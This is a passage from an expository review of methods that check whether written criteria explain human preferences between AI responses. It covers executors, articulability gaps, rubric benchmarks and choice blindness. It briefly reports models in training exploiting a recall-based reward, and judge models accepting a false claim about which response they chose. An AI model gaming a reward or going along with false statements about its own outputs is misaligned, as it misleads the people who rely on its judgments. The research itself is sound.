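Clifford and colleagues separate three jobs that a single language model often does. A discoverer proposes the principles, an annotator votes on each pair according to each principle, and an executor turns the list into a final choice. They argue that a score reflects both the list and its executor, and they tested this by keeping the principles fixed while changing the executor, across 18 combinations of three datasets (PRISM, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena) and six models.

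Their usual executor is a language model that reads the whole list and both responses. A majority vote counts the annotator's votes, and a priority vote follows the most accurate principle that applies. A decision tree and LightGBM each learn a rule from the training votes. The decision tree checks one principle at a time, and LightGBM adds up the results of many small trees. The table gives the average percentage of held-out choices that each executor reproduced, with the original principles and with a refined set.

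| Executor | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote agreed on 73.4% of pairs. Executors with those accuracies would agree on about 53% if their mistakes were unrelated, so their mistakes overlap a good deal. Yet the same principles led to opposite choices on more than a quarter of the pairs. Clifford and colleagues suggest that the language model does better because it can fill in missing criteria and settle conflicts by its own preferences. That would improve the predictions but make the list of principles a worse explanation of them.

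The decision tree did poorly partly for a mathematical reason. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ endpoints to reproduce a majority vote among $d$ principles, where $d$ is odd. For 29 principles, that is 16,384 endpoints. A tree small enough to read has to follow a few principles in order and ignore the rest. Choosing an executor therefore means assuming something about how people combine their reasons, and a higher score is only weak evidence for that assumption.

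The votes also depend on the model. When two models both labelled an original principle as applicable, they voted for the same response 72.2% of the time, compared with 80.5% when a single model was run twice. Clifford and colleagues emphasise this eight-point difference, which does suggest that models interpret the same words differently. But most of the disagreement would remain with only one model, since nearly a fifth of its votes change between runs. It is therefore better to run the annotator more than once when scoring criteria this way.

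To get the refined principles, the researchers tried each candidate on a small sample of training pairs. They dropped candidates that rarely applied or were often wrong, and had a model rewrite the borderline ones based on where they had succeeded and failed. Refinement improved the majority vote by almost four points and the language model by one. Agreement between those two executors rose to 78.4%, with a margin of about four points on each figure. Models agreed on the votes about as often as before, at 73.0%, and slightly less often on whether a principle applied.

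Many refined principles contain exceptions. One calls for concrete specifics "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format". Such exceptions specify in advance what to do when principles conflict, which may be why the executors diverge less.

The scores of individual principles were a poor guide to the quality of a list. When the researchers picked the principles with the best individual scores, they got lists full of near-duplicates, but picking principles that corrected one another's errors gave more varied lists. A majority vote predicted new choices about equally well with either kind of list, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer one account of what people value over the other.

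### Explaining choices nobody made

Methods that tell a model which response won need a further check. A proposed one, the reversed-label control, would reuse Findeis and colleagues' swap of winners and losers to find out which criteria depend on people's choices:

1. Copy the training pairs and swap the winner and loser in every pair of the copy.
2. Run the same model, with the same prompts and settings, several times on each version.
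3. Have someone who doesn't know which lists came from which version match the criteria that mean the same thing. "More formal" and "less formal" count as opposites.
4. Compare how often each criterion appears for the real and the reversed choices, and how well each list predicts real held-out choices under a majority vote.

For the dripping tap, a model told that A won might praise its numbered steps and clarity, while a model told that B won might praise its friendly tone and also its clarity. If "clear" appeared in 70% of the real runs and 65% of the reversed ones, it would be almost no evidence of what readers wanted. "Numbered steps" would pass if it appeared often for the real choices and was replaced by "flowing prose" for the reversed ones. A label such as "tone" might appear in both lists because it doesn't specify which tone readers preferred, so each criterion has to state the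 preference itself.

A third version of the data, with winners picked by coin toss, would also be useful. A good method should still find a pattern in the reversed choices, the opposite of the original one. Because random choices contain no pattern, any criteria that survive screening on them would show how much the method produces from noise.

The model's own preferences complicate the comparison. If it prefers numbered answers, it may be more likely to give numbering as the reason when they win, even if readers chose them for another reason. It would help to repeat the analysis on pairs where the model's own verdict differs from people's.

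A criterion could pass the control and still not be faithful. The control rules out criteria that a model would generate whatever people chose, but a criterion that only correlates with people's real reason will also reverse when the labels are reversed, so it would pass too.

### How much the written criteria leave out

A list of criteria can also be incomplete. If a model trained on the full text predicts choices better than the criteria do, the text contains something relevant that the criteria leave out. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, measured this difference in coding, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million recorded human judgments, mostly total counts of votes and other engagement, and set up 42 prediction tasks. They used existing outcomes,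 such as whether a journal or conference accepted a paper or how many upvotes a story received, instead of asking people to compare texts.

The study compared models with access to different information. One used only programs, which can check features such as whether code runs or how long a text is. Another also used written criteria, with a judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scoring the texts on each criterion. A third, the full-text model, was an 8-billion-parameter language model trained on the texts and their outcomes, sometimes with the criterion scores attached. The articulability gap is the full-text model's AUC minus the AUC of the model that uses programs and criteria.

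Short stories posted to Reddit's WritingPrompts forum had one of the largest gaps. Given one highly upvoted story and one that was not, the programs ranked the popular story higher 60.9% of the time. Adding criteria raised this to 66.5%, and the full-text model reached 79.2%. The gap is therefore 0.792 − 0.665 = 0.127. To compare tasks, Spangher and colleagues divide each model's gain over guessing by the full-text model's gain:

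$$\text{articulated share} = \frac{0.665 - 0.5}{0.792 - 0.5} = \frac{0.165}{0.292} \approx 57\%$$

Programs alone account for 37%, and the written criteria add about 19 points. The remaining 43% is predictable from the text but missing from the criteria.

The table applies the same arithmetic to seven of the 28 tasks for which Spangher and colleagues could measure a gap.

| Outcome to predict | Programs | Programs and criteria | Full text | Gap | Articulated share |
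|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story upvotes | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 0.127 | 57% |
| Citations of research papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 0.164 | 58% |
| Votes for mathematics answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 0.048 | 74% |
| Joke upvotes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 0.039 | 85% |
| Agency replies to public comments | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 0.041 | 88% |
| Accepted programming answers | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 0.031 | 88% |
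| Placement on a news home page | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 0.011 | 95% |

The criteria captured at least 85% of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, law and journalism, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. The figure for a single task can differ from the figure for its field, as it does for votes on mathematics answers. The humour result surprised the researchers, who had expected preferences in humour to be among the hardest to put into words.

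The gaps were also smallest for selections by experts and largest for crowd votes, and they tended to grow with the number of people involved. Spangher and colleagues connect this with the idea that groups share standards nobody can fully state. A less interesting possibility is that crowds mix several tastes that one list of criteria can't describe. Spangher and colleagues tested a version of this by fitting separate models to subfields, which left the story gap almost unchanged (0.126 against 0.124). Differences between individuals are harder to rule out because most of their data contain only totals.

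The full-text model doesn't fully account for human judgment. For one machine-learning conference, Spangher and colleagues had several reviews of each paper. The average recommendation of half the reviewers predicted the final decision with an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.777 for the full-text model and 0.668 for the criteria-based model. The reviewers had an advantage because they had read the whole paper, while the models had only the abstract and some metadata. Even so, the articulability gap could be small while both models remain far from matching human judgment.

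### Undiscovered criteria

The gap might simply mean that the search for criteria stopped too soon. Spangher and colleagues estimate what is missing with capture–recapture, a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to see. If most animals in a new catch belong to known species, few species probably remain. Here a criterion plays the part of a species, and the estimate is

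$$\text{possible further gain} \le G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

where $G$ is the AUC gained during the search and $\mu$ is the fraction of proposals in the last round that were new. For story upvotes, $G$ was 0.015 and $\mu$ was 0.367, so further searching should add at most 0.009. That would lift the criteria from 0.665 to 0.674, still far below 0.792.

The formula assumes that a search finds the more valuable criteria first. To test it, the researchers cut earlier searches short and compared the formula's bound with what the later rounds gained. They say in a footnote that the bound held at all 30 cut-off points, but the detailed results show that it held at 18. Most of the failures were in early rounds.

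A bigger problem is that the bound covers only what one search would find if it continued. A different search can find more, so the bound is not a limit on what words can express. When Spangher and colleagues added criteria found by other published methods, the AUC for stories rose by 0.038 to 0.703, though the bound allowed a gain of only 0.009. The gain also exceeded the bound on ten of 13 tasks. The extra criteria raised the articulated share for stories from 57% to about 70%. Across the 13 tasks, the average share left out fell from 38% to 21% once the researchers included both the extra criteria and the bound.

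A gap remained on most tasks, so a weaker form of the researchers' main finding still holds. They also point out that no experts in the fields wrote criteria for the study. Someone who knows what fiction readers enjoy might add criteria that the automatic searches missed.

### Cues that may or may not count

The full-text model can also score too well because it learns cues unrelated to the work. For example, if a bot added a notice to accepted code changes, the notice would reveal the outcome. Spangher and colleagues call such cues spurious and look for them by scrambling the words of each text. If a criterion about pacing still predicts the outcome, it must be picking up something cruder. They also compare texts that share a suspected cue, such as similar length or the same year. A language model then judges whether each feature concerns the quality of the work or the circumstances around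 it. To test this audit, they added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones. The audit flagged both criteria that detected the mark and none of the 112 genuine criteria.

Once researchers have identified a cue, they delete it from the text, compare only texts that share it, or subtract its estimated effect from the model's score. Subtracting the effects of 70 cues lowered the full-text model's AUC for story upvotes from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above the criteria's AUC. But the full-text model's AUC stayed above the criteria's in only three of the 13 tasks where researchers tried this subtraction. For acceptance at the machine-learning conference, it fell to 0.654, just below the criteria's 0.668.

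Spangher and colleagues consider this test too harsh because it also removes real quality that happens to accompany a cue. For example, a longer story may also be better. Their objection is fair, but it doesn't settle the other ten gaps.

Their definition of "spurious" also suits a study of quality better than a study of how people judge. The cues they removed include short, broken-up paragraphs in stories, memorable titles on papers and grammatical slips in abstracts, and readers and reviewers may well respond to all of them. If the aim is to explain Maria's choice, an audit that removed the numbered layout as a surface feature would remove the real reason for it. Either kind of study should exclude a bot's notice or an error in data collection. Features that a reader could see should stay in until an experiment shows that they have no effect.

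### Articulable to which model?

The most predictive criterion for joke upvotes was "virality/shareability", which nearly restates the outcome. It works only because the judge model can already predict roughly what people share. A person given the same criterion might not be able to apply it. Spangher and colleagues accept that what counts as articulable depends on the judge, and repeated several tasks with other models to see how much.

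Seven judges were tried on two tasks, predicting which mathematics answers and which programming answers won a bounty. The AUC with programs and criteria varied across judges by 0.023 for mathematics and 0.031 for programming, and Gemma-4-31B did best on both. Combining all seven judges added at most 0.005. Rewording the scoring instructions for two of the other judges made almost no difference, so Gemma's lead doesn't seem to come from instructions that happened to suit it.

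The choice of judge mattered more on other tasks. For story upvotes, the weakest judge reached 0.619 and the strongest 0.660, while programs alone gave 0.612. With the same written criteria, the articulated share would be 41% with the weakest judge and 55% with the strongest, measured against the full-text model's 0.792. For jokes, the judges' scores differed by up to 0.073, which is more than the joke gap. The researchers think part of this difference arose because they used Gemma to develop the joke criteria.

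Stronger judges generally recovered more, and none of those tested had more than 70 billion parameters, so a better judge might narrow the gaps. Spangher and colleagues estimate that an ideal judge would add at most 0.031, but they extrapolated this from the models they had. The full-text model could also improve. On the two bounty tasks, its AUC rose by about 0.03 each time the training data doubled, with no sign of levelling off, although the criteria accounted for most of that gain.

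The judges' agreement on single criteria is more troubling for explaining human judgments than their overall results. On the bounty tasks, the typical correlation between Gemma's scores on a criterion and another judge's ranged from 0.16 to 0.59. Two judges can be similarly accurate overall but disagree about which answers have "airtight steps", in which case the phrase doesn't identify any one quality that people could have been responding to.

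### What choosing by the criteria loses

Developers who reward models for meeting written criteria may lose whatever the criteria omit. Spangher and colleagues looked for this first in human writing, using tasks in which people had favoured some texts over others written for the same prompt or question. They had the criteria model and the full-text model each select a text, then counted how often people had favoured it. The full-text model did better in 13 of 16 tasks, by 17 percentage points for paper citations and six for story upvotes.

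They then collected 18 responses generated by language models for each prompt, along with real human ones, and had both models rank them. The full-text model's top-ranked response fell on average at about the 70th percentile of the criteria model's ranking, while the criteria model's top-ranked response fell at only about the 60th percentile of the full-text model's ranking. For a prompt about a necromancer, the criteria model preferred a scene between a master and an apprentice, half of it dialogue, with strong escalation and a payoff. The full-text model preferred a first-person account with no dialogue and a distinctive voice.

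Spangher and colleagues conclude that emphasising articulated criteria loses unstated preferences, but that emphasising unstated preferences doesn't lose the articulated criteria. The evidence for this is weaker than that from human writing. Some asymmetry is expected, because the full-text model can use most of what the criteria measure, while the criteria model has no access to anything else in the text. No readers judged the generated texts, and the researchers didn't train a model on either kind of score. Both steps would be needed to find out whether a model trained on the criteria writes stories that people like less.

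## Comparing the criteria with the reasons people write

Prediction tests use only people's choices. Some datasets also include the reasons people gave, so the criteria can be compared more directly with what people say mattered to them. If readers of the two dripping-tap answers keep writing that they liked the numbered steps, a list of criteria that omits layout is incomplete, even if it predicts their choices well. This comparison assumes the stated reasons are accurate, but people can be wrong about why they chose an answer.

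### From comments to a score

Researchers should collect people's reasons before showing them any model-generated criteria. Otherwise people may repeat the model's ideas, and their agreement would be weak evidence that the criteria match what they attend to when they judge.

The next step is to split each comment into single claims. "A is quick to read and tells you to turn off the water" makes two claims, and a criterion could match one but not the other. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used GPT-5 to split comments from HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which expert annotators explain their choices, and told it to merge duplicates and drop statements that were vague, neutral or contradictory. They read 93 of the results and found that the claims accurately reflected the original comments.

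But these rules remove a lot of what people write. The instructions were to keep only criticisms, so Maria's comment that A "got straight to the point" would probably be removed. They also required removing conflicting statements about a pair, which makes the annotators look more unanimous than they were.

Someone then has to decide which criteria match which claims. In most of these studies, another language model does this. Suppose that people made $M$ claims, of which $H$ match at least one criterion, and that the model's list has $K$ criteria, of which $U$ match nothing. *RubricBench* uses these measures:

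$$\text{recall}=\frac{H}{M}\qquad \text{precision}=1-\frac{U}{K}\qquad F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{recall}\cdot\text{precision}}{\text{recall}+\text{precision}}$$

Recall is the share of people's claims that the list covers. Precision is the share of criteria on the list that match something people wrote. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

For example, suppose readers of the dripping-tap answers made five claims between them, and a model wrote eight criteria.

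| What readers wrote | Matching criteria |
|---|---|
| A gets straight to the point | "Answers the question directly"; "Names the repair in the first sentence" |
| The numbered steps are easy to follow | "Gives the steps as a numbered list" |
| A tells you to shut off the water | "Tells the reader to shut off the water first" |
| B's sympathy sounds fake | None |
| A sounds like a real plumber | None |

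The model's other four criteria are a friendly tone, the price of a washer, a warning about overtightening and advice on when to call a plumber. Three of the five claims match a criterion, so recall is 0.60. Four of the eight criteria match a claim, so precision is 0.50, and F1 is about 0.55.

These scores depend on the matching rules. Two of the matched criteria express the same claim, and a one-to-one rule would count only one of them. They would also change if the matcher ignored whether people liked or disliked a quality. "Uses a friendly tone" would then match the complaint about fake sympathy, since both concern tone.

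| Matching rule | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several criteria can match one claim | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Each criterion and each claim can match only once | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Several can match, and direction doesn't matter | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

Researchers need to set the rules for the comparison before they see the results. They should also compare lists of the same length, because a model can raise its recall just by writing more criteria.

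### Matches that would happen anyway

Broad criteria match almost any comment. The criterion "Gives useful information" could match three or four of the readers' claims about the tap, and it would match comments about a recipe just as well. A match rate means little until researchers know how often irrelevant criteria would match.

Movva and colleagues measured this for WIMHF. Some annotators in the Community Alignment dataset had written explanations, which WIMHF never used. For 5,000 pairs, a language model checked whether the explanation mentioned any of the roughly four features that were active on that pair. It found a match for 60.4% of the explanations. When the researchers substituted four random features that were inactive on the pair, 33.3% still matched. A standard correction for chance gives

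$$\frac{0.604-0.333}{1-0.333}\approx 0.41$$

so WIMHF's features achieved about 41% of the possible improvement over random ones.

That is decent evidence that the features are related to what people say, but the test was lenient. An explanation with three reasons counted as a match if just one of them matched a feature. The matcher was also instructed to ignore whether a feature made people like a response more or less. One annotator wrote "I love the idea of an alternative lifestyle in the bohemian quarter", and the matcher paired this with a feature for recommending off-the-beaten-path options. Across the dataset, that feature lowered a response's win rate by 7 percentage points. The match supports the idea that people notice such recommendations, but this annotator's preference was the opposite of the one WIMHF reports for the group.

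The random features were also a weak baseline. A feature is inactive when the two responses don't differ much on it, and people rarely explain a choice by something that is the same in both. Any accurate description of how the responses differed would probably have matched people's reasons more often than the random features did, even if nobody cared about those differences. A harder comparison would use other real differences between the same two responses.

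The 60.4% figure may also be too low, because many explanations were short and because annotators chose from four responses, so a comment could concern one that wasn't in the pair. But some mismatches do look like WIMHF's mistakes. One annotator praised a plot outline for being the most structured. The outline gave a number of minutes for each part of the story, and WIMHF's strongest feature for it was a focus on time management.

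### A standard written before anyone compares responses

Experts wrote the human criteria in *RubricBench* from the instruction alone, without seeing either response, so the criteria aren't reasons for choosing one response over the other. The benchmark tests whether a model can reproduce a standard, and it has no record of what raters noticed.

The benchmark contains 1,147 pairs from existing preference datasets. For each instruction, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no checks covering both explicit and implied requirements. If the user wanted a walking tour for elderly people, for instance, the checks could include whether the tour has rest breaks and accessible routes. A senior reviewer then merged the two lists, keeping only the points on which they agreed. Most of the final rubrics have four to six items.

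The researchers compared the experts' rubrics with those from five automatic methods. The automatic rubrics covered between 26% and 54% of the experts' items, and between 54% and 76% of the automatic criteria matched none of them. The method with the shortest rubrics, averaging 4.4 items, had the fewest unmatched criteria but covered 35% of the experts' items. The method with the longest rubrics, averaging 15.4 items, covered 48%, but 73% of its criteria were unmatched.

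Most of these unmatched criteria were probably relevant to the task but broader than the experts' items or different from them, so *RubricBench* makes them sound worse than they probably are by calling them hallucinations. A criterion counted as a match only if it would accept and reject essentially the same responses as an expert's item, so "explains the repair clearly" wouldn't match "gives the steps in order". In a separate analysis, a language model rated how necessary each criterion was for the task. It gave the lowest rating, for irrelevant or invented requirements, to 17.9% of model-written criteria and 10.1% of human-written ones.

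Even so, the experts' rubrics were much more useful for picking the preferred response. DeepSeek-v3.2 picked correctly in 57.8% of pairs with its own rubrics and 84.9% with the experts' rubrics. The gap was between 22 and 28 percentage points for all seven judge models in this comparison. Two people who judged 100 of the pairs were right 92% of the time with the experts' rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini, so the judge models' ability to apply a rubric doesn't seem to be the main problem.

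This gap is limited evidence about people's judgments because the researchers looked for pairs in which the rejected response was at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, had better formatting or sounded more confident. This selection leaves out many ordinary cases in which people choose the longer or better-formatted response. The criterion "gives more detail" will therefore often fail on this benchmark, even if it describes what people usually reward.

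The safety pairs show that a standard for judging responses can differ greatly from a description of what people want. Judges that wrote their own rubrics picked the preferred response in 25% to 39% of these pairs. With the experts' rubrics, which included rules about when to refuse, they did so in at least 89%. But "Refuses harmful requests" would not accurately describe what LMArena voters wanted, even if it matched an expert's item exactly.

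### Choosing the same response for different reasons

HelpSteer3 is better suited to the question because its annotators explained choices between responses they had read. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 of its pairs, each with three to seven human claims. They asked 19 language models to list five reasons and then choose a response. Another model scored each match from 0 to 1, giving partial credit when a reason identified a problem but missed an important detail. A one-to-one rule stopped one broad reason from matching several claims. They call the resulting measure rationale consistency:

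$$RC=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{M_k}$$

Here $S_k$ is the highest total score that one-to-one matching allows on pair $k$, $M_k$ is the number of human claims about that pair, and $N$ is the number of pairs. The measure is a form of recall, so unmatched model-generated reasons don't lower it.

The best models scored only around 0.4. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the preferred response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts rejected response A because it left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit. They preferred B but criticized it for omitting the idea of playing in advance. Both models also chose B. o3 found three of these four problems, but o3-mini matched none of the experts' claims and instead praised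 B's emoji, its labelled options and its heading, which stated that the advertisements were under 100 characters.

A score of 0.4 is hard to interpret by itself. A model that can list only five reasons can't cover six or seven claims, so even a perfect list would sometimes fall short of 1. People would also miss some of one another's reasons, so scoring one annotator's reasons against another's would give a realistic target for the models. The difference between o3 and o3-mini is more informative because both faced the same limits.

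Another team at Alibaba found a similar pattern in HelpSteer3 when they compared models' critiques of the responses with the annotators' own (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*). By their measure, 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, as did 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44.2% of those from a reward model with seven billion parameters. The same models rarely reached correct answers to mathematics problems through bad reasoning. The difference makes sense, because guessing picks the right response half the time but seldom solves a mathematics problem.

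A critique is "flawed" here if it differs too much from what the annotators wrote, so even a true critique can fail if it focuses on a minor point. In an example about the causes of the French Revolution, a model prefers the right answer for its structure, while the human annotator wrote that the other answer contains historical errors.

To check their measure, Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro directly whether each critique was sound, its answers matched 36 of the labels. When they had it compare the main points of each critique with those of the human critique and scored the overlap by F1, the results matched 45. Comparing all the points and using recall matched 46, but a difference of one case is too small to matter. They preferred F1 partly because models in training exploited recall, presumably by listing more points. For training, they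 counted a critique as sound if its F1 was above 0.5. The eight criteria for the dripping tap would pass this cut-off with an F1 of 0.55, but would fail under one-to-one matching, which gives 0.46.

Training a model to predict choices can make its reasons less like people's. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a model's rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21 after training that rewarded only correct verdicts. The share of its reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When training also rewarded reasons that matched people's, consistency rose to 0.37. Such training may produce better judges, but it weakens the test, since a model that has learned to imitate written reasons will match them whether or not it has learned how people judge. WIMHF's result avoids this problem because the method was not given the explanations.

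The gap also appears outside text. In *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences*, Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic (2026) collected 29 studies in which 2,073 people in total chose between designs such as app screens and answered questions about them. They gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 the same images, usually with a description of the audience, and had the models simulate the participants. GPT-4.1 picked the most popular design in 53% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 in 65%. The simulated justifications differed from the human ones whether or not the choices agreed.

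People often pointed to a specific difference, such as a button being on the left instead of the right. The models tended to cite clarity or visibility as strengths, sometimes for elements that were identical in every design. Some people wrote that they disliked all the options, but the models never produced such a response.

Kuric and colleagues report a semantic similarity of about 0.70 between human and simulated answers. They turned the answers into embeddings, averaged the human ones and the simulated ones, and compared the two averages. Two sets of answers about the same app screen could therefore have similar averages while giving quite different reasons. Similarity in vocabulary was only about 0.25. Answers that the models produced under different settings had a semantic similarity of about 0.9 to one another, so changing the settings mattered less than replacing people with a model.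 Only 36% of the tasks asked people outright why they had made their choice, and some human answers were sparse, so some of the answers compared may not have been reasons for choosing.

### The same criteria with different weights

A list of criteria could match every reason people write and still misrepresent how much each one matters to them. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, compared weights without using written reasons. They took about 500 pairs of responses from each of three settings: code completion, requested edits to existing code, and programming help in a chat. A language model proposed criteria by describing how the responses differed, and human annotators proposed others after reviewing examples. A model then merged the two lists.

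The researchers used a language model to record which response in each pair better met each criterion. They then fitted one logistic regression to developers' choices and a separate one to the verdicts of each of 13 judge models. For criterion $i$, $\beta_{H,i}$ is the developers' coefficient and $\beta_{J,i}$ is a judge's. A positive $\beta_{J,i}-\beta_{H,i}$ means that the criterion has more weight in the judge's verdicts than in developers' choices.

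Judges and developers weighted eight criteria significantly differently across the three settings. In chat, the judges gave more weight than developers to explanations of the code, and less to details specific to the developer's problem. In code completion, they put too much weight on functional correctness and too little on making the code explicit. In one pair of completions, the developer chose the version that spelled out the starting case of a calculation, while five of the eight judges that gave a consistent verdict chose the shorter version.

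Comparing lists of reasons could easily miss such differences. If developers and judges both wrote "explains the code", the matcher would count it as agreement. Mittal and colleagues also avoid depending on what developers remember or bother to write down, but their weights are correlations, like WIMHF's. They also merged the model's criteria with the annotators', so the study doesn't show how well the model's own list would have matched the human one.

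### Doubtful matches and missing reasons

Using a language model as the matcher adds uncertainty. In *RubricBench*, people agreed with the matching model on 79% of a sample of 200 criteria. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because most criteria matched nothing. If the people and the model each marked 70% of the criteria as unmatched, they would agree on 58% even if their decisions were unrelated. The agreement corrected for chance would be $(0.79-0.58)/(1-0.58)$, or 0.50. The actual figure could differ somewhat because the researchers didn't draw the sample purely at random. Still, this estimate suggests that recall and precision on this benchmark are approximate.

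*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* replaced its matching model with a stronger one, and the scores hardly changed ($R^2=0.983$). The ranking of models therefore probably doesn't depend on which of the two matchers is used, but both could be too lenient in the same way. It is safer to have people check a sample of the matches without knowing which method produced the criteria. Researchers can also mix in criteria from unrelated prompts, since a matcher that accepts many of them is too lenient.

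Short comments are a harder problem because better matching can't recover what people left out. If readers judged by six criteria but wrote down only two, a list of exactly those six would have perfect recall but a precision of only 0.33, because the other four would match nothing in the comments. Collecting comments from more readers would recover some of the missing reasons, but only for the group as a whole. Precision is therefore weaker evidence than recall, since a criterion that matches nothing may be wrong or may be one that people used but didn't mention.

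Maria wrote one reason for her choice, that A got straight to the point. The model's original list was accuracy, directness, tone and formatting. Only directness would match her reason, so the list would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.25. But directness had no effect on her choice, and formatting, which decided it, would count as unmatched.

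## How far people's reasons and approval can be trusted

If mistakes like Maria's are common, a list of criteria that matches people's written reasons may only repeat those mistakes. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how common such mistakes are, and the best evidence on each side comes from rather different kinds of choice.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

In *Verbal Reports on Mental Processes*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 shoppers which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when the interviewer asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some shoppers may have suspected it had but not wanted to sound silly.

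People also say they were influenced by things that had no effect on them. In another of their experiments, students read an extract from the novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

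Nisbett and Wilson think that people asked for a reason judge which causes sound plausible, using theories they share with everyone around them, rather than looking back at what happened in their minds. The best evidence for this is an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows. Women read a job applicant's file and judged the applicant. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, so they could measure how much each fact changed the judgments. They asked the women how much each fact had influenced them, and asked outsiders who never saw the file to guess.

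| Judgment | Correlation of readers' reports with the true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Readers were right about what influenced their judgments of intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count, but outsiders guessed just as well. On the other three judgments, the readers' reports were useless but still resembled the outsiders' guesses. Each correlation covers only five facts, so the exact figures could easily have come out differently. Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't give an error rate for ordinary choices.

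A language model has been trained on a great deal of writing about what makes an answer good, so its position is much like that of outsiders who made no choice themselves. If readers draw their reasons from the same ideas, the model's criteria will match those reasons even when neither describes how anyone judged. One useful check would be to have outsiders guess the readers' reasons. If the model's criteria match the guesses as well as they match the reasons readers gave, the match is weak evidence of how readers judged.

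### Explaining a choice they didn't make

The stocking study can't show that any particular shopper gave a wrong reason, because some people would have picked the rightmost pair anyway. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment that can show this for individuals. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap immediately on 46 of 354 of these trials, or 13%. Counting every later sign of suspicion raised this to no more than 26%. The researchers call the effect choice blindness.

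When explaining a swapped choice, some people praised a feature that only the rejected face had, which can't have been why they chose the other one. Others described the face they had really chosen, and many comments were too general to trace to either. Raters who didn't know which trials involved a swap found the explanations for swapped and real choices equally confident, detailed and emotional. Researchers therefore can't identify the genuine reasons by how sincere they sound.

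Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the trick with AI responses. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset. For four of the pairs, the page that asked for a reason showed only the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. People objected on 18 of the 200 swapped trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

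Language models then classed each justification by the response it drew on, and Wu checked the results by hand.

| What the person wrote | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the response they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| A reason that fits the response they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| A reason that fits the swapped-in response | 42 | 21% |
| A reason too vague to trace, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

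In one case, a person chose an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then showed the other response, in which Lucifer was itself a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the moon and sun. The person praised this claim as "specific and accurate".

In the table, people's reasons look more reliable than the 9% detection rate suggests. Only 42 of the 200 were clear rationalizations of a choice the person had not made. In 69 (62%) of the 111 undetected cases with traceable reasons, the reasons fitted the response the person had actually chosen. Those people seem to have remembered something of what they liked, and some may have noticed the swap and kept quiet. Nine people who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu correctly argues that silent detection makes no difference to the training data, but it does affect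 whether people's reasons are worth reading. A reason can fit the chosen response and still be wrong about why the person chose it, as Maria's was.

The preferences may also have been weak to begin with. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, so they probably had little preference between the responses in many pairs, and people more easily lose track of a choice they hardly cared about. Wu also points out that professional annotators often have both responses in view throughout. Researchers who want reasons should keep both responses on the screen and mark the chosen one.

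Asking a judge model for reasons doesn't avoid the problem, because some models accept a choice they didn't make. Wu let 15 models choose between responses, then told them they had preferred the other one. Nine almost always corrected the false claim, but they could reread what they had just written. When the first answer was only a letter, without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Three other models also did significantly worse, while six still corrected the claim nearly every time.

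### Comparing stated weights with fitted ones

The evidence in favour of self-report comes mostly from experiments in which each person chooses many times between options that differ on several attributes, then says how much each attribute mattered. Researchers fit a statistical model to the person's choices to estimate a weight for each attribute, and correlate the stated weights with the fitted ones. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

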